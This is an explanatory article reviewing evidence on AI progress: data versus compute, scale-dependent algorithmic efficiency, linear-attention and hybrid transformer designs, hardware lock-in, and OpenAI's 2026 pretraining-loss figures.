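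They also expect data quality to matter less for larger models. A small network has little capacity, so learning from bad text leaves less room for good text, while a large one may have room for almost all of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on the same text dozens of times works worse than training on more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites similar evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

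But data still mattered a good deal at a much larger scale than Patel and Han's. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments by Nvidia that trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, which takes about 5 × 10^22 operations. Their average score on ten tasks was 53.2 with one public dataset and 60.1 with another, a larger difference than the gain from the new type of layer that the paper proposes. The same work suggests one reason why good data help. A model trained on a fact repeated a hundred times in identical words often couldn't use it to answer a question, but it could when the training text stated the fact in varied ways.

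Gains in test scores are harder to interpret than gains in loss. People who build training datasets choose text that resembles the tests, so some of the twelvefold gain may reflect better preparation for multiple-choice questions. One of Gundlach's co-authors said that their paper is not evidence for the importance of data, in reply to readers who had taken it that way. The paper measures loss, and the co-author considers the link between loss and performance on real tasks poorly understood.

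### How fast methods are improving now

Estimates of the overall rate remain very uncertain. A newsletter review by Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times less compute each year for the same ability, including error bars. The reviewer's best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The reviewer, who helped produce the 22,000 figure, conceded that Whitfill's objection might be "quite a devastating rebuttal" to it.

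The review tests the best guess, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer one would be about a million times as efficient, although their designs are fairly similar. Better data and scale-dependent methods both help to explain such a large gain, but the reviewer isn't sure that either is enough. Scale dependence also can't easily explain why models improved in the year before the review, when training compute grew little, but better data explain that more easily.

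More published results may not settle whether efficiency gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its estimates of yearly progress at a fixed budget varied sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units of its capability scale. It had too few comparable models across different levels of compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

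How much past progress came from compute matters most to people who expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve its methods so fast that progress accelerates without more computers. If past gains came largely from growing compute, forecasts of such an explosion rest on inflated estimates of progress in methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that the estimates are inflated but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their new methods with ones only months old.

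In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a roughly threefold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the new methods at the 2025 level of compute. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, not much less than the reported gain.

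The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted support this reasoning. Each time compute triples, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by a factor of only about 1.5. The figure of 352 is so large because it covers many triplings and always uses the LSTM as the baseline. A company that updates its baseline every few months would count each improvement only near the scale at which it appeared.

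Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. His correction also applies only to measuring improvements, not to finding them. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent method may show little benefit in a small experiment, or even do worse than the method it would replace. If the largest affordable run stops growing, researchers may never see the method's benefit. Forethought thinks this could count for or against an intelligence explosion. Progress at constant compute was slower in the past than people assumed, but each new level of compute may make a different set of methods worth finding, so there might be more to discover if an explosion began with much larger computers.

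### The 2020 prediction

On the best current evidence, the LSTM's loss falls more slowly than the transformer's as training compute grows, so the gap widens, contrary to some researchers' 2020 prediction that other architectures would scale about as well from a lower starting point. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, a 352-fold disadvantage means a delay of a little over four years. With the fitted exponents, that delay lengthens by about four months every year.

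The LSTM also kept improving. Its loss followed a power law across the whole range that Gundlach and colleagues used for their fit, with an exponent about three quarters of the 2017-style transformer's. On these figures, without transformers the reducible loss would have fallen about three quarters as fast for the same growth in compute, with no sudden halt. This supports the claim that deep learning is a general learning method and counts against the strongest form of the claim that progress depended on the transformer. The comparison may make the LSTM look better than it was in practice, though, because it counts only operations. LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips, so a company might have been unable to run the larger experiments on any budget. The tests also stopped well short of 100 million parameters, the size at which some people expected recurrent networks to run into trouble.

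The size of the gap between transformers and LSTMs is also a reason to doubt that the field would have gone without the transformer for long. Forethought argues that even a poorly designed transformer built in 2026 would be obviously better than an LSTM, perhaps 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. On that view, the idea would have become easier to discover as compute grew.

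The prediction has held up better for designs closer to the transformer, and for images, where convolutional networks kept pace with transformers. It has not been tested on newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM. Gundlach and colleagues left these out because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer.

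## What has happened to the proposed replacements for the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a type of recurrent network from the 1990s, but companies have since trained much newer alternatives at full scale. Alibaba, Moonshot and NVIDIA have all released large language models in which most layers don't use ordinary self-attention. All three companies kept it in a minority of layers, because every design so far that needs less computation is worse than attention in some way.

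### Why attention is expensive

Self-attention compares each token with itself and with every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. Every attention head in every layer makes this many comparisons.

Memory is often the tighter limit when a model writes an answer. The computer stores the key and value of every earlier token in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them, and it rereads the whole cache for each new token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculated how much one layer has to store for a text of 32,768 tokens.

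| Type of layer | What it stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, 32 heads | A key and a value per token for each head | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention | The same, but groups of four heads share keys and values | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention with a sliding window | Only the latest 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | One fixed-size table per head | 1 MiB |

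A model with 32 standard layers would need about 17 gigabytes for a single conversation of this length. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up only about 14 gigabytes.

Most recent transformers already use forms of attention that need less memory, such as grouped-query attention or multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values. These shrink the cache by a constant factor, but its size still doubles when the length of the text doubles. The problem has grown as people use models as agents that read whole code repositories and work for hours. Several 2026 models accept a million tokens, and full attention over that many would require 500 billion comparisons for one head in one layer.

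### Keeping a memory of fixed size

Linear attention saves memory by dropping the softmax function. The result for the token at position t is then a plain sum over the tokens so far:

y_t = v_1(k_1·q_t) + v_2(k_2·q_t) + … + v_t(k_t·q_t)

Here k and v are the keys and values, and q_t is the new token's query. Since the same query appears in every term, the network can add up everything else in advance:

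S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T, and y_t = S_t q_t

S is a table of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The layer updates S once per token and can then discard the token.

Adding everything into one table causes errors. Suppose a text gives a door code as 4 and later corrects it to 7. Both values go into the table under the same key, so looking up the code returns 11. The delta rule fixes this by erasing the old entry before writing the new one. Gated DeltaNet also lets the whole table fade:

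S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + v_t k_t^T

The network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. α sets how much of the table to keep, and β sets how much of the old entry to erase. If both are close to 1, the lookup returns about 7.

State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba, work similarly. Their state is a list of numbers, and at each token the layer shrinks every number by some factor and adds new information.

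These designs are recurrent networks, but unlike the LSTM, chips can train them in parallel. An LSTM passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step, so its steps must run in order. In these designs, the state only goes through multiplications and additions determined by the tokens. A chip can group such steps freely, as it can add a long column of numbers in pairs, so a thousand tokens take about ten rounds of combining.

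Linear attention can also do some things that ordinary attention can't. Merrill and colleagues doubled the erasing term by replacing β with 2β, which lets the update swap two entries in the table when β is near 1. The cup-swapping puzzle needs this operation, and a transformer probably can't solve that puzzle in one pass when the list is long.

Networks that use linear attention struggle to copy a passage word for word or find one detail far back in the text, because they store what they read in tables of limited capacity. A table whose keys have 96 numbers can keep at most 96 keys fully separate. The model that Merrill and colleagues trained has 30 such tables per layer, so a layer can hold at most 2,880 entries before they start to interfere with one another, and a long document has many times more tokens than that. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026),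 these networks are faster than ordinary attention only on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens.

### Comparing with fewer tokens

Sparse attention keeps the softmax but compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version is a sliding window over the latest few thousand tokens. Older tokens can influence the result only if other layers have carried their information forward.

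A newer version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, uses a lightweight form of attention called an indexer to score the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. In Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the indexer selects up to 2,048 positions per query, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In a text of a million tokens, that is about one in 490. Every token stays in the cache, so a token skipped at one step is still available at the next.

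This design depends on the indexer finding the right tokens. The indexer must also process the whole text for every query, so computation still grows with the square of the text's length, though it starts much lower.

### Diffusion, loops and Pathway's BDH

Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes. During training, engineers hide random tokens and the network learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. To write 1,000 tokens, an ordinary model needs 1,000 passes through its layers, each computing one new token. A diffusion model that writes them in 50 rounds needs only 50 passes, but each recomputes the whole block. It does more arithmetic but reads its weights from memory far fewer times, which helps on chips that have plenty of arithmetic capacity and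 too little memory bandwidth. The method is less simple than writing from left to right, where all the earlier tokens are settled before the next one is computed.

Diffusion language models usually fill in the blanks with a transformer that lacks the mask that hides later words, so they aren't really rivals to the transformer. World models and continual learning methods also mainly change what a network learns, or when, rather than how its layers pass information.

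Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, save parameters but so far have used compute less efficiently than ordinary ones. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) summarizes research in which they beat ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but closed only about 34 to 50 percent of the gap between those and ordinary transformers that used the same compute.

The company Pathway presents its BDH models as the start of a "post-transformer" era. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes the first of them, the 2025 model Dragon Hatchling, as a simulation of how connections between brain cells strengthen during learning. The table in linear attention works in a related way, since an entry grows when the key and the value are both large there. BDH may therefore share linear attention's weakness in exact recall. Pathway tested its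 newer model, BDH-CQ, on the visual puzzles of the 2019 ARC-AGI benchmark and reported that it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Those puzzles are short, so the result is little evidence of how the design would handle long documents or scale as a general language model.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts, which people sometimes list among the alternatives to the transformer, changes the small network that follows attention rather than attention itself. It replaces that network with many such networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, so it processes each token with only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, about 4 percent.

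This lets a model store far more knowledge for the same amount of arithmetic. But all the experts have to be in memory, and chips have to send tokens to whichever chip holds the chosen expert. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a way to reduce that traffic. The model compresses each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, and the savings allow four times as many experts. NVIDIA trained models with and without this change on the same trillion tokens, each with about 8 billion active parameters. The compressed version scored 52.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, and the ordinary one scored 48.3 percent. Moonshot then used a version of this method in Kimi K3. The method works with both attention and linear attention, so its success isn't evidence that either one is better.

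### What released models use

Most of the new designs have reached users as hybrids, which interleave a few attention layers with layers that need less compute. The attention layers look up exact details, and the other layers keep a running summary.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | Layers that pass information between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | 48 billion, 3 billion | About three linear to one full attention |
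| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | 120 billion, 12 billion | Mostly Mamba-2, a few attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion | Mostly Mamba-2, a few attention |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 2026 | 9 billion, all active | 24 Gated DeltaNet, 8 attention |
| Olmo Hybrid, 2026 | 7 billion, all active | Three Gated DeltaNet to one attention |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 69 linear, 24 full attention |

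The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives the layer counts for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Moonshot, which publishes under the name of its chatbot, Kimi, gives the counts for K3 in its model card. K3 has one more attention layer than the 23 that an exact three-to-one ratio would give. Kimi Linear also has an extra attention layer at the end, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Before choosing the ratio, the Kimi team compared several at equal compute and found that three to one worked best, with one to one close behind.

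Other models go further. Zamba2, a family of small hybrids, has an attention block at only about one in six layer positions. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 linear layers and replaces all 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones.

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, went in the opposite direction. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, mostly used an older kind of linear attention, without the delta rule. Its M2 model, released that October, returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax's engineers said that the hybrid had matched full attention on standard tests but had done worse on problems that needed many reasoning steps, and that the software for full attention was more mature.

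Moonshot published its results in the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task they tested. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It needed up to 75 percent less cache, as one would expect if three of every four layers keep no cache.

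Merrill and colleagues ran the most transparent comparison. They replaced three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same loss on web text and 49 percent fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those savings are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.5 and 2. Gundlach and colleagues found that the refinements between a 2017-style transformer and a modern one were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.3 to 2.7 at small scale.

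The hybrid didn't lead on every test. At the end of pretraining, it did better than the transformer on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse on code and open questions. After further training on selected data, it led in every area of the main test suite but lost slightly on two of the four tests the team had held back. On a test of finding information in long texts, it scored 76.9 against the transformer's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both models used the same method for extending their context, but the transformer was ahead at 4,000 tokens. The layers the team replaced had used a sliding window, so the result shows that linear attention beats short-window attention, but not how it compares with full attention in every layer.

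NVIDIA's speed figures are harder to interpret. Nemotron 3 Nano produced text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly clean comparison because the Qwen model is a transformer with the same total and active parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a 7.5-fold speed advantage over Qwen3.5-122B, but that model is also a hybrid, so its slowness can't be due to a lack of layers that need less computation. NVIDIA ran the Qwen model in a 16-bit number format. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported that a four-bit format alone made NVIDIA's own model 2.43 times as fast as the 16-bit version. In that later test, NVIDIA's model was 2.34 times as fast as the Qwen model. Much of the reported speed therefore comes from number formats and other engineering.

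Alibaba's figures isolate the effect of context length more clearly. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the largest Qwen3.5 model generated text 3.5 times as fast as an older Alibaba transformer with 32,000 tokens of context, and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. The older model had 22 billion active parameters, not many more than the newer one's 17 billion. Layers that need less computation should give an advantage that grows with context length, while a better number format would help about equally at both lengths.

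Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how many layers of each type their strongest models contain, and they rarely disclose even the number of parameters, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading models are plain transformers, hybrids or something unpublished. TheSequence observes that almost every frontier model contains a transformer, but that would also be true of a hybrid with eight attention layers out of 32. The public evidence therefore comes from open models, which trail the leaders. Kimi (2026) called K3 its most capable model but ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

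### Removing one obstacle after another

In August 2026, Beren Millidge, the researcher who attributes much recent progress to better data, argued that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a network from improving as it grows. Many people instead see it as a search for small changes that lower the loss at a fixed size. According to Millidge, regular scaling curves appear only after engineers have removed all the serious obstacles, and this is why the field discovered scaling so late.

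Residual connections are his clearest case. In a simple stack of layers, each layer multiplies the signal, so it fades or explodes over many layers, as it does over many steps in a recurrent network. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the original signal can pass through. Attention then removed the LSTM's fixed-size state and the need to pass corrections back through many time steps.

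Mixture of experts removed another obstacle, the need to compute with every parameter for every token. Millidge puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones at about 10 trillion. Grouped-query attention and similar methods cut the number of values a chip has to read from memory and helped extend context from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Normalizing queries and keys hardly affects the loss of a small model but keeps large models stable during training.

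This fits Patel and Han's caution that small-scale tests miss the value of methods that make larger runs possible. It also fits the design of Kimi K3, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers because a single running total eventually becomes too crowded. Raschka reports that this improved results slightly and raised training cost by about 4 percent.

Millidge's account is easy to apply after the fact, though, because one can say that any change that helps has removed an obstacle. The account would be more convincing if it had named the next obstacle in advance. It also has trouble explaining the Olmo comparison, since the hybrid learned from fewer tokens at a size where the transformer was still improving steadily. Millidge partly answers this by treating obstacles as inefficiencies that start small and get worse with scale, so removing one can help early.

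If Millidge is right, the transformer of 2017 would have stalled long ago without a series of repairs. The remaining obstacle is that attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length. Millidge thinks nobody has found a way to avoid this without giving something up, and he expects designers to keep looking for better compromises. In his view, a fixed-size state can't fully replace a memory that grows with the text, because the later parts of a text usually contain new information.

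### When a modified transformer stops being one

Researchers don't agree on what to call the hybrids. Merrill and colleagues describe switching to a "fundamentally different architecture", while Zhang and colleagues present theirs as a "drop-in replacement" for full attention. Both descriptions are reasonable. Qwen3.5, for example, keeps the transformer's overall plan, including the small networks and the residual connections, but three quarters of the layers that pass information between tokens are recurrent.

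A strict definition of a transformer would require every token to be able to draw directly on every earlier one. K3 meets this definition in 24 of its 93 layers. K3.1 Pro is a borderline case because every earlier token is available, but each query can read only 2,048 of them. The 2017 transformer also used attention to connect an input sentence to its translation. Most language models have since dropped this use of attention but are still called transformers.

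For forecasting, it helps to know which of the transformer's limits a new model still has. A hybrid would postpone a stall caused by long contexts needing too much memory and computation, because only a quarter of its layers keep a cache that grows with the context. It would still be limited by a shortage of good text, though it might learn somewhat more from the same text.

Whether hybrids count as transformers matters for the claim that progress depends on the transformer. If every hybrid counts, almost nothing could refute the claim. If hybrids don't count, Moonshot's most capable model is already evidence against it, because it is built mostly from other layers. The narrower claim that the best language models need some attention has held up so far, since every large model in the table uses it.

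### A better design, or a locked-in one?

The transformer may dominate because it is better, or because chips, software and researchers' habits all favor it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She warned that chips built for specific tasks would make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas.

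The transformer suits graphics chips because its calculations are mostly large matrix multiplications, which these chips do fastest. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a design that trains efficiently attracts more tests, better tools and more investment, which make it look even better. But the paper stresses that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

Software creates a similar advantage. A coding agent sends its whole conversation to the server at every step, so the server saves its work on the part it has already processed. With ordinary attention, the server can reuse that work up to any token, because each token has its own key and value. A fixed-size state blends all the tokens together, so the server can resume only from points where it kept a copy. Moonshot had to write new code for this, which it gave to the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running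 models. At K3's launch prices, a million input tokens cost $3.00 normally and $0.30 if the server could reuse its earlier work. With the 90 percent reuse that Moonshot reports for coding, the average is $0.57. Without that code, customers could have paid about five times as much for input tokens, even with a cheaper architecture.

The hardware lottery can't explain everything. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs needed many times more compute than transformers, measured in operations rather than hours on a chip. How well a design fits the hardware doesn't affect that count, although years of practice in tuning transformers might. Attention also has a real advantage in exact recall from a long text, so the hybrids' designers kept attention layers.

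The fast spread of hybrids is also evidence against strong lock-in. Moonshot published a 48-billion-parameter version of its design in October 2025 and announced one with 2.8 trillion parameters nine months later. But the designs that spread all suit graphics chips. Zhang and colleagues made theirs efficient with an algorithm that processes the text in chunks, and Merrill and colleagues adjusted the shape of theirs until it trained about as fast as the transformer. Hardware may still be excluding ideas that need different chips, and nobody can count the designs that researchers never tried. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for transformers may have held back text diffusion, though the transformers inside most diffusion models should run well on such chips.

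Concentrated research could also produce lock-in, if too few people work on anything else. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they measured how unequally papers were spread over keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for nearly all use. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science publications grew from 40 percent to over 55 percent.

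Lu and colleagues also treated each stable noun in the abstracts as an idea and tracked when it appeared and disappeared. New ideas surged after AlexNet in 2012 and after the transformer in 2017, and then declined. The number of ideas in use fell below its expected ceiling at the end of each wave, and the shortfall was slight after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Lu and colleagues argue that a dominant design uses up the variety from which its successor would have come, and they found the same pattern after major advances in structural biology. They consider the data since 2022 too thin for a firm conclusion about large language models.

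The narrowing is probably real, but the study is weaker evidence about architectures. Keywords across computer science would become more concentrated because AI grew, even if AI researchers worked on as wide a range of designs as before. A break in 2017 also doesn't show that the transformer caused it, since investment in deep learning was rising quickly at the time. Lu and colleagues report that 53.81 percent of nearly 919,000 changes of subfield ended in AI. But that count starts in 1990, and AI had a net gain of researchers every year, so the figure can't show what the transformer changed. Keywords are also a rough measure of ideas, because "attention" covers both the 2017 mechanism and the sparse version that K3.1 Pro uses. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentration can be efficient, but they are concerned about whether enough variety remains for the next breakthrough.

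AI may weaken the software part of the lock-in. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that make a new type of layer run fast. In a separate 48-hour run, K3 designed a small chip for a tiny model with its own architecture. The chip worked in simulation, though it is far from one that could train a large model. Writing fast code for an unfamiliar design used to take scarce specialists months, and if AI can do that work, researchers can test more alternatives to the transformer fairly.

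The nine months between Kimi Linear and K3 are the best available guide to how long it would take to switch architectures if transformers reached a limit. This estimate applies only to a design that already works and runs well on existing chips. A design that needed new chips would take longer, because companies would first have to develop and manufacture them.

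## Measurements of whether frontier progress is slowing

How soon anyone will need a successor to the transformer depends on whether current models are still improving. Figures OpenAI published in 2026 show that its pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, but its models became far more capable during that time, and in early 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. In late 2024, while the loss was flat, many people thought models had stopped improving. Companies reportedly no longer saw enough benefit from larger pretraining runs, and journalists declared scaling dead.

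### The wall of 2024

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support the view that progress is slowing. It cost customers 15 times as much per input token as GPT-4o and 10 times as much per output token, and many people found it disappointing. In the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, guesses that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Lockwood, in personal notes titled *GPT 4.5*, called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

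Part of the explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. According to leaked data, it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A run 100 times as large would have needed about 800,000 of the newer chips, which are about three times as fast, to finish in a similar time. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Even a more efficient run that needed only half of OpenAI's chips would have tied them up for three months. A hundredfold increase every two years would also require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. On this view, companies had paused scaling up pretraining until they could build more data centers.

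Researchers had also found a way to get more ability from the same compute by training models to reason at length before answering.

### How ability can rise while the loss stays the same

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of existing text. If a document contains "37 × 48 = 1776", the model has to predict the answer right after the equals sign, and it may well fail. When a user asks the same question, a reasoning model can first take the easy steps of writing that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 8 is 296, then add the two. It can't write these steps when predicting the document's text, so the loss on that document stays the same however good the model becomes at working things out.

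Reinforcement learning makes this kind of working more reliable. A pretrained model that solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten may solve it most of the time after enough training on checked attempts. Labs measure pretraining loss on the base model, before this training, so the loss doesn't reflect the improvement.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrates this with several models that have almost the same loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His figures are in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into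 one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, so the scaling law had not broken, and its better pretraining gave it 10 more points. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

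METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025, reached about 6 hours, or 90 times GPT-4's figure. But the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss.

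Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of this kind of progress happens outside pretraining. Across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, log-perplexity and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in ECI scores. At the same log-perplexity, a model released a year later would typically score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace (range 35 to 75 percent) remained with pretraining held constant. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently.

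The timing of the acceleration also points to reinforcement learning as a cause. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to improve faster in the same few months that companies adopted reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. One index, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no change of pace. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The exception therefore fits this explanation, but it also suggests that the acceleration was narrower than the other measures imply.

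### What OpenAI published

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post giving the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its codebase. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the following probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next token | What it could newly do, according to Pachocki |
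|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematical results |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, so a model that gives one token a probability of 90 percent and the next 25 percent has a typical probability of about 47 percent. Small differences between models multiply over a passage. Over 20 tokens, roughly a line or two of code, the newest model in the table gives the right text about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does.

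Pachocki argues that perplexity has tracked the general ability of models better than any benchmark. Nobody would test GPT-2 on most of today's benchmarks, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered those from GPT-2's time, but OpenAI has kept tracking perplexity. He regards post-training mostly as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining created. On that view, GPT-4's pretraining made step-by-step reasoning possible, and the later reasoning models used it. He expects further major abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give what comes next a probability of about one half. He wants companies to agree not to pass certain levels until they can monitor such models.

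He also concedes several limits. Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out advances after pretraining, such as the ones behind o3. Nobody knows how far it can fall, because some of the text is unpredictable.

The unknown floor makes a stall especially hard to detect. When log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.68, the avoidable part of the loss halves if the floor is 0.60 but shrinks by only 17 percent if the floor is 0.30. Continued progress would also look like a stall on a plot if, as Pachocki expects, the curve flattens as models near the floor while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability.

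Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a line with one bend to data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

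The slow rate averages a period of fast progress with a plateau. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the bend. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI then made almost no progress on this measure until GPT-5.3, so the factor of seven mostly compares 2026 with a plateau. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, so log-perplexity had already fallen at least half as fast as in 2026 once before.

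The scaling law gives a rough idea of how large the change was. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that language model loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 would then take about 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 about 45 times. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so the 45-fold figure could be off by a lot. Still, training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and steady growth at that rate doesn't come close to explaining the 2026 pace.

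Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Researchers may work on several improvements for years and then combine them in one new series of models, so the loss falls all at once. The chip shortage of 2025 could have had a similar effect, because the first large run after a delay would use several years of growth in compute. In either case, the pace should drop again once the backlog is gone. But compute probably doesn't fully explain the acceleration, at least across the industry. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the earlier trend.

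AI may also be speeding up the research itself. Pachocki says automation played a smaller part in the 2026 acceleration, but that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks a burst of AI-assisted discoveries in pretraining could come as early as 2027. This explanation fits the latest models better than the bend in February, because much of the work on models released then must have been done in 2025, when AI agents were weaker. If it is right, progress need not slow when the backlog is gone.

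Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the bend is partly an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI's test text is code, and companies have been training models on more and more code. A model trained on twice as much code will predict code better even if it has learned little else. Pachocki admits that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out text is also small, by OpenAI's own account, though he doubts that this explains the bend.

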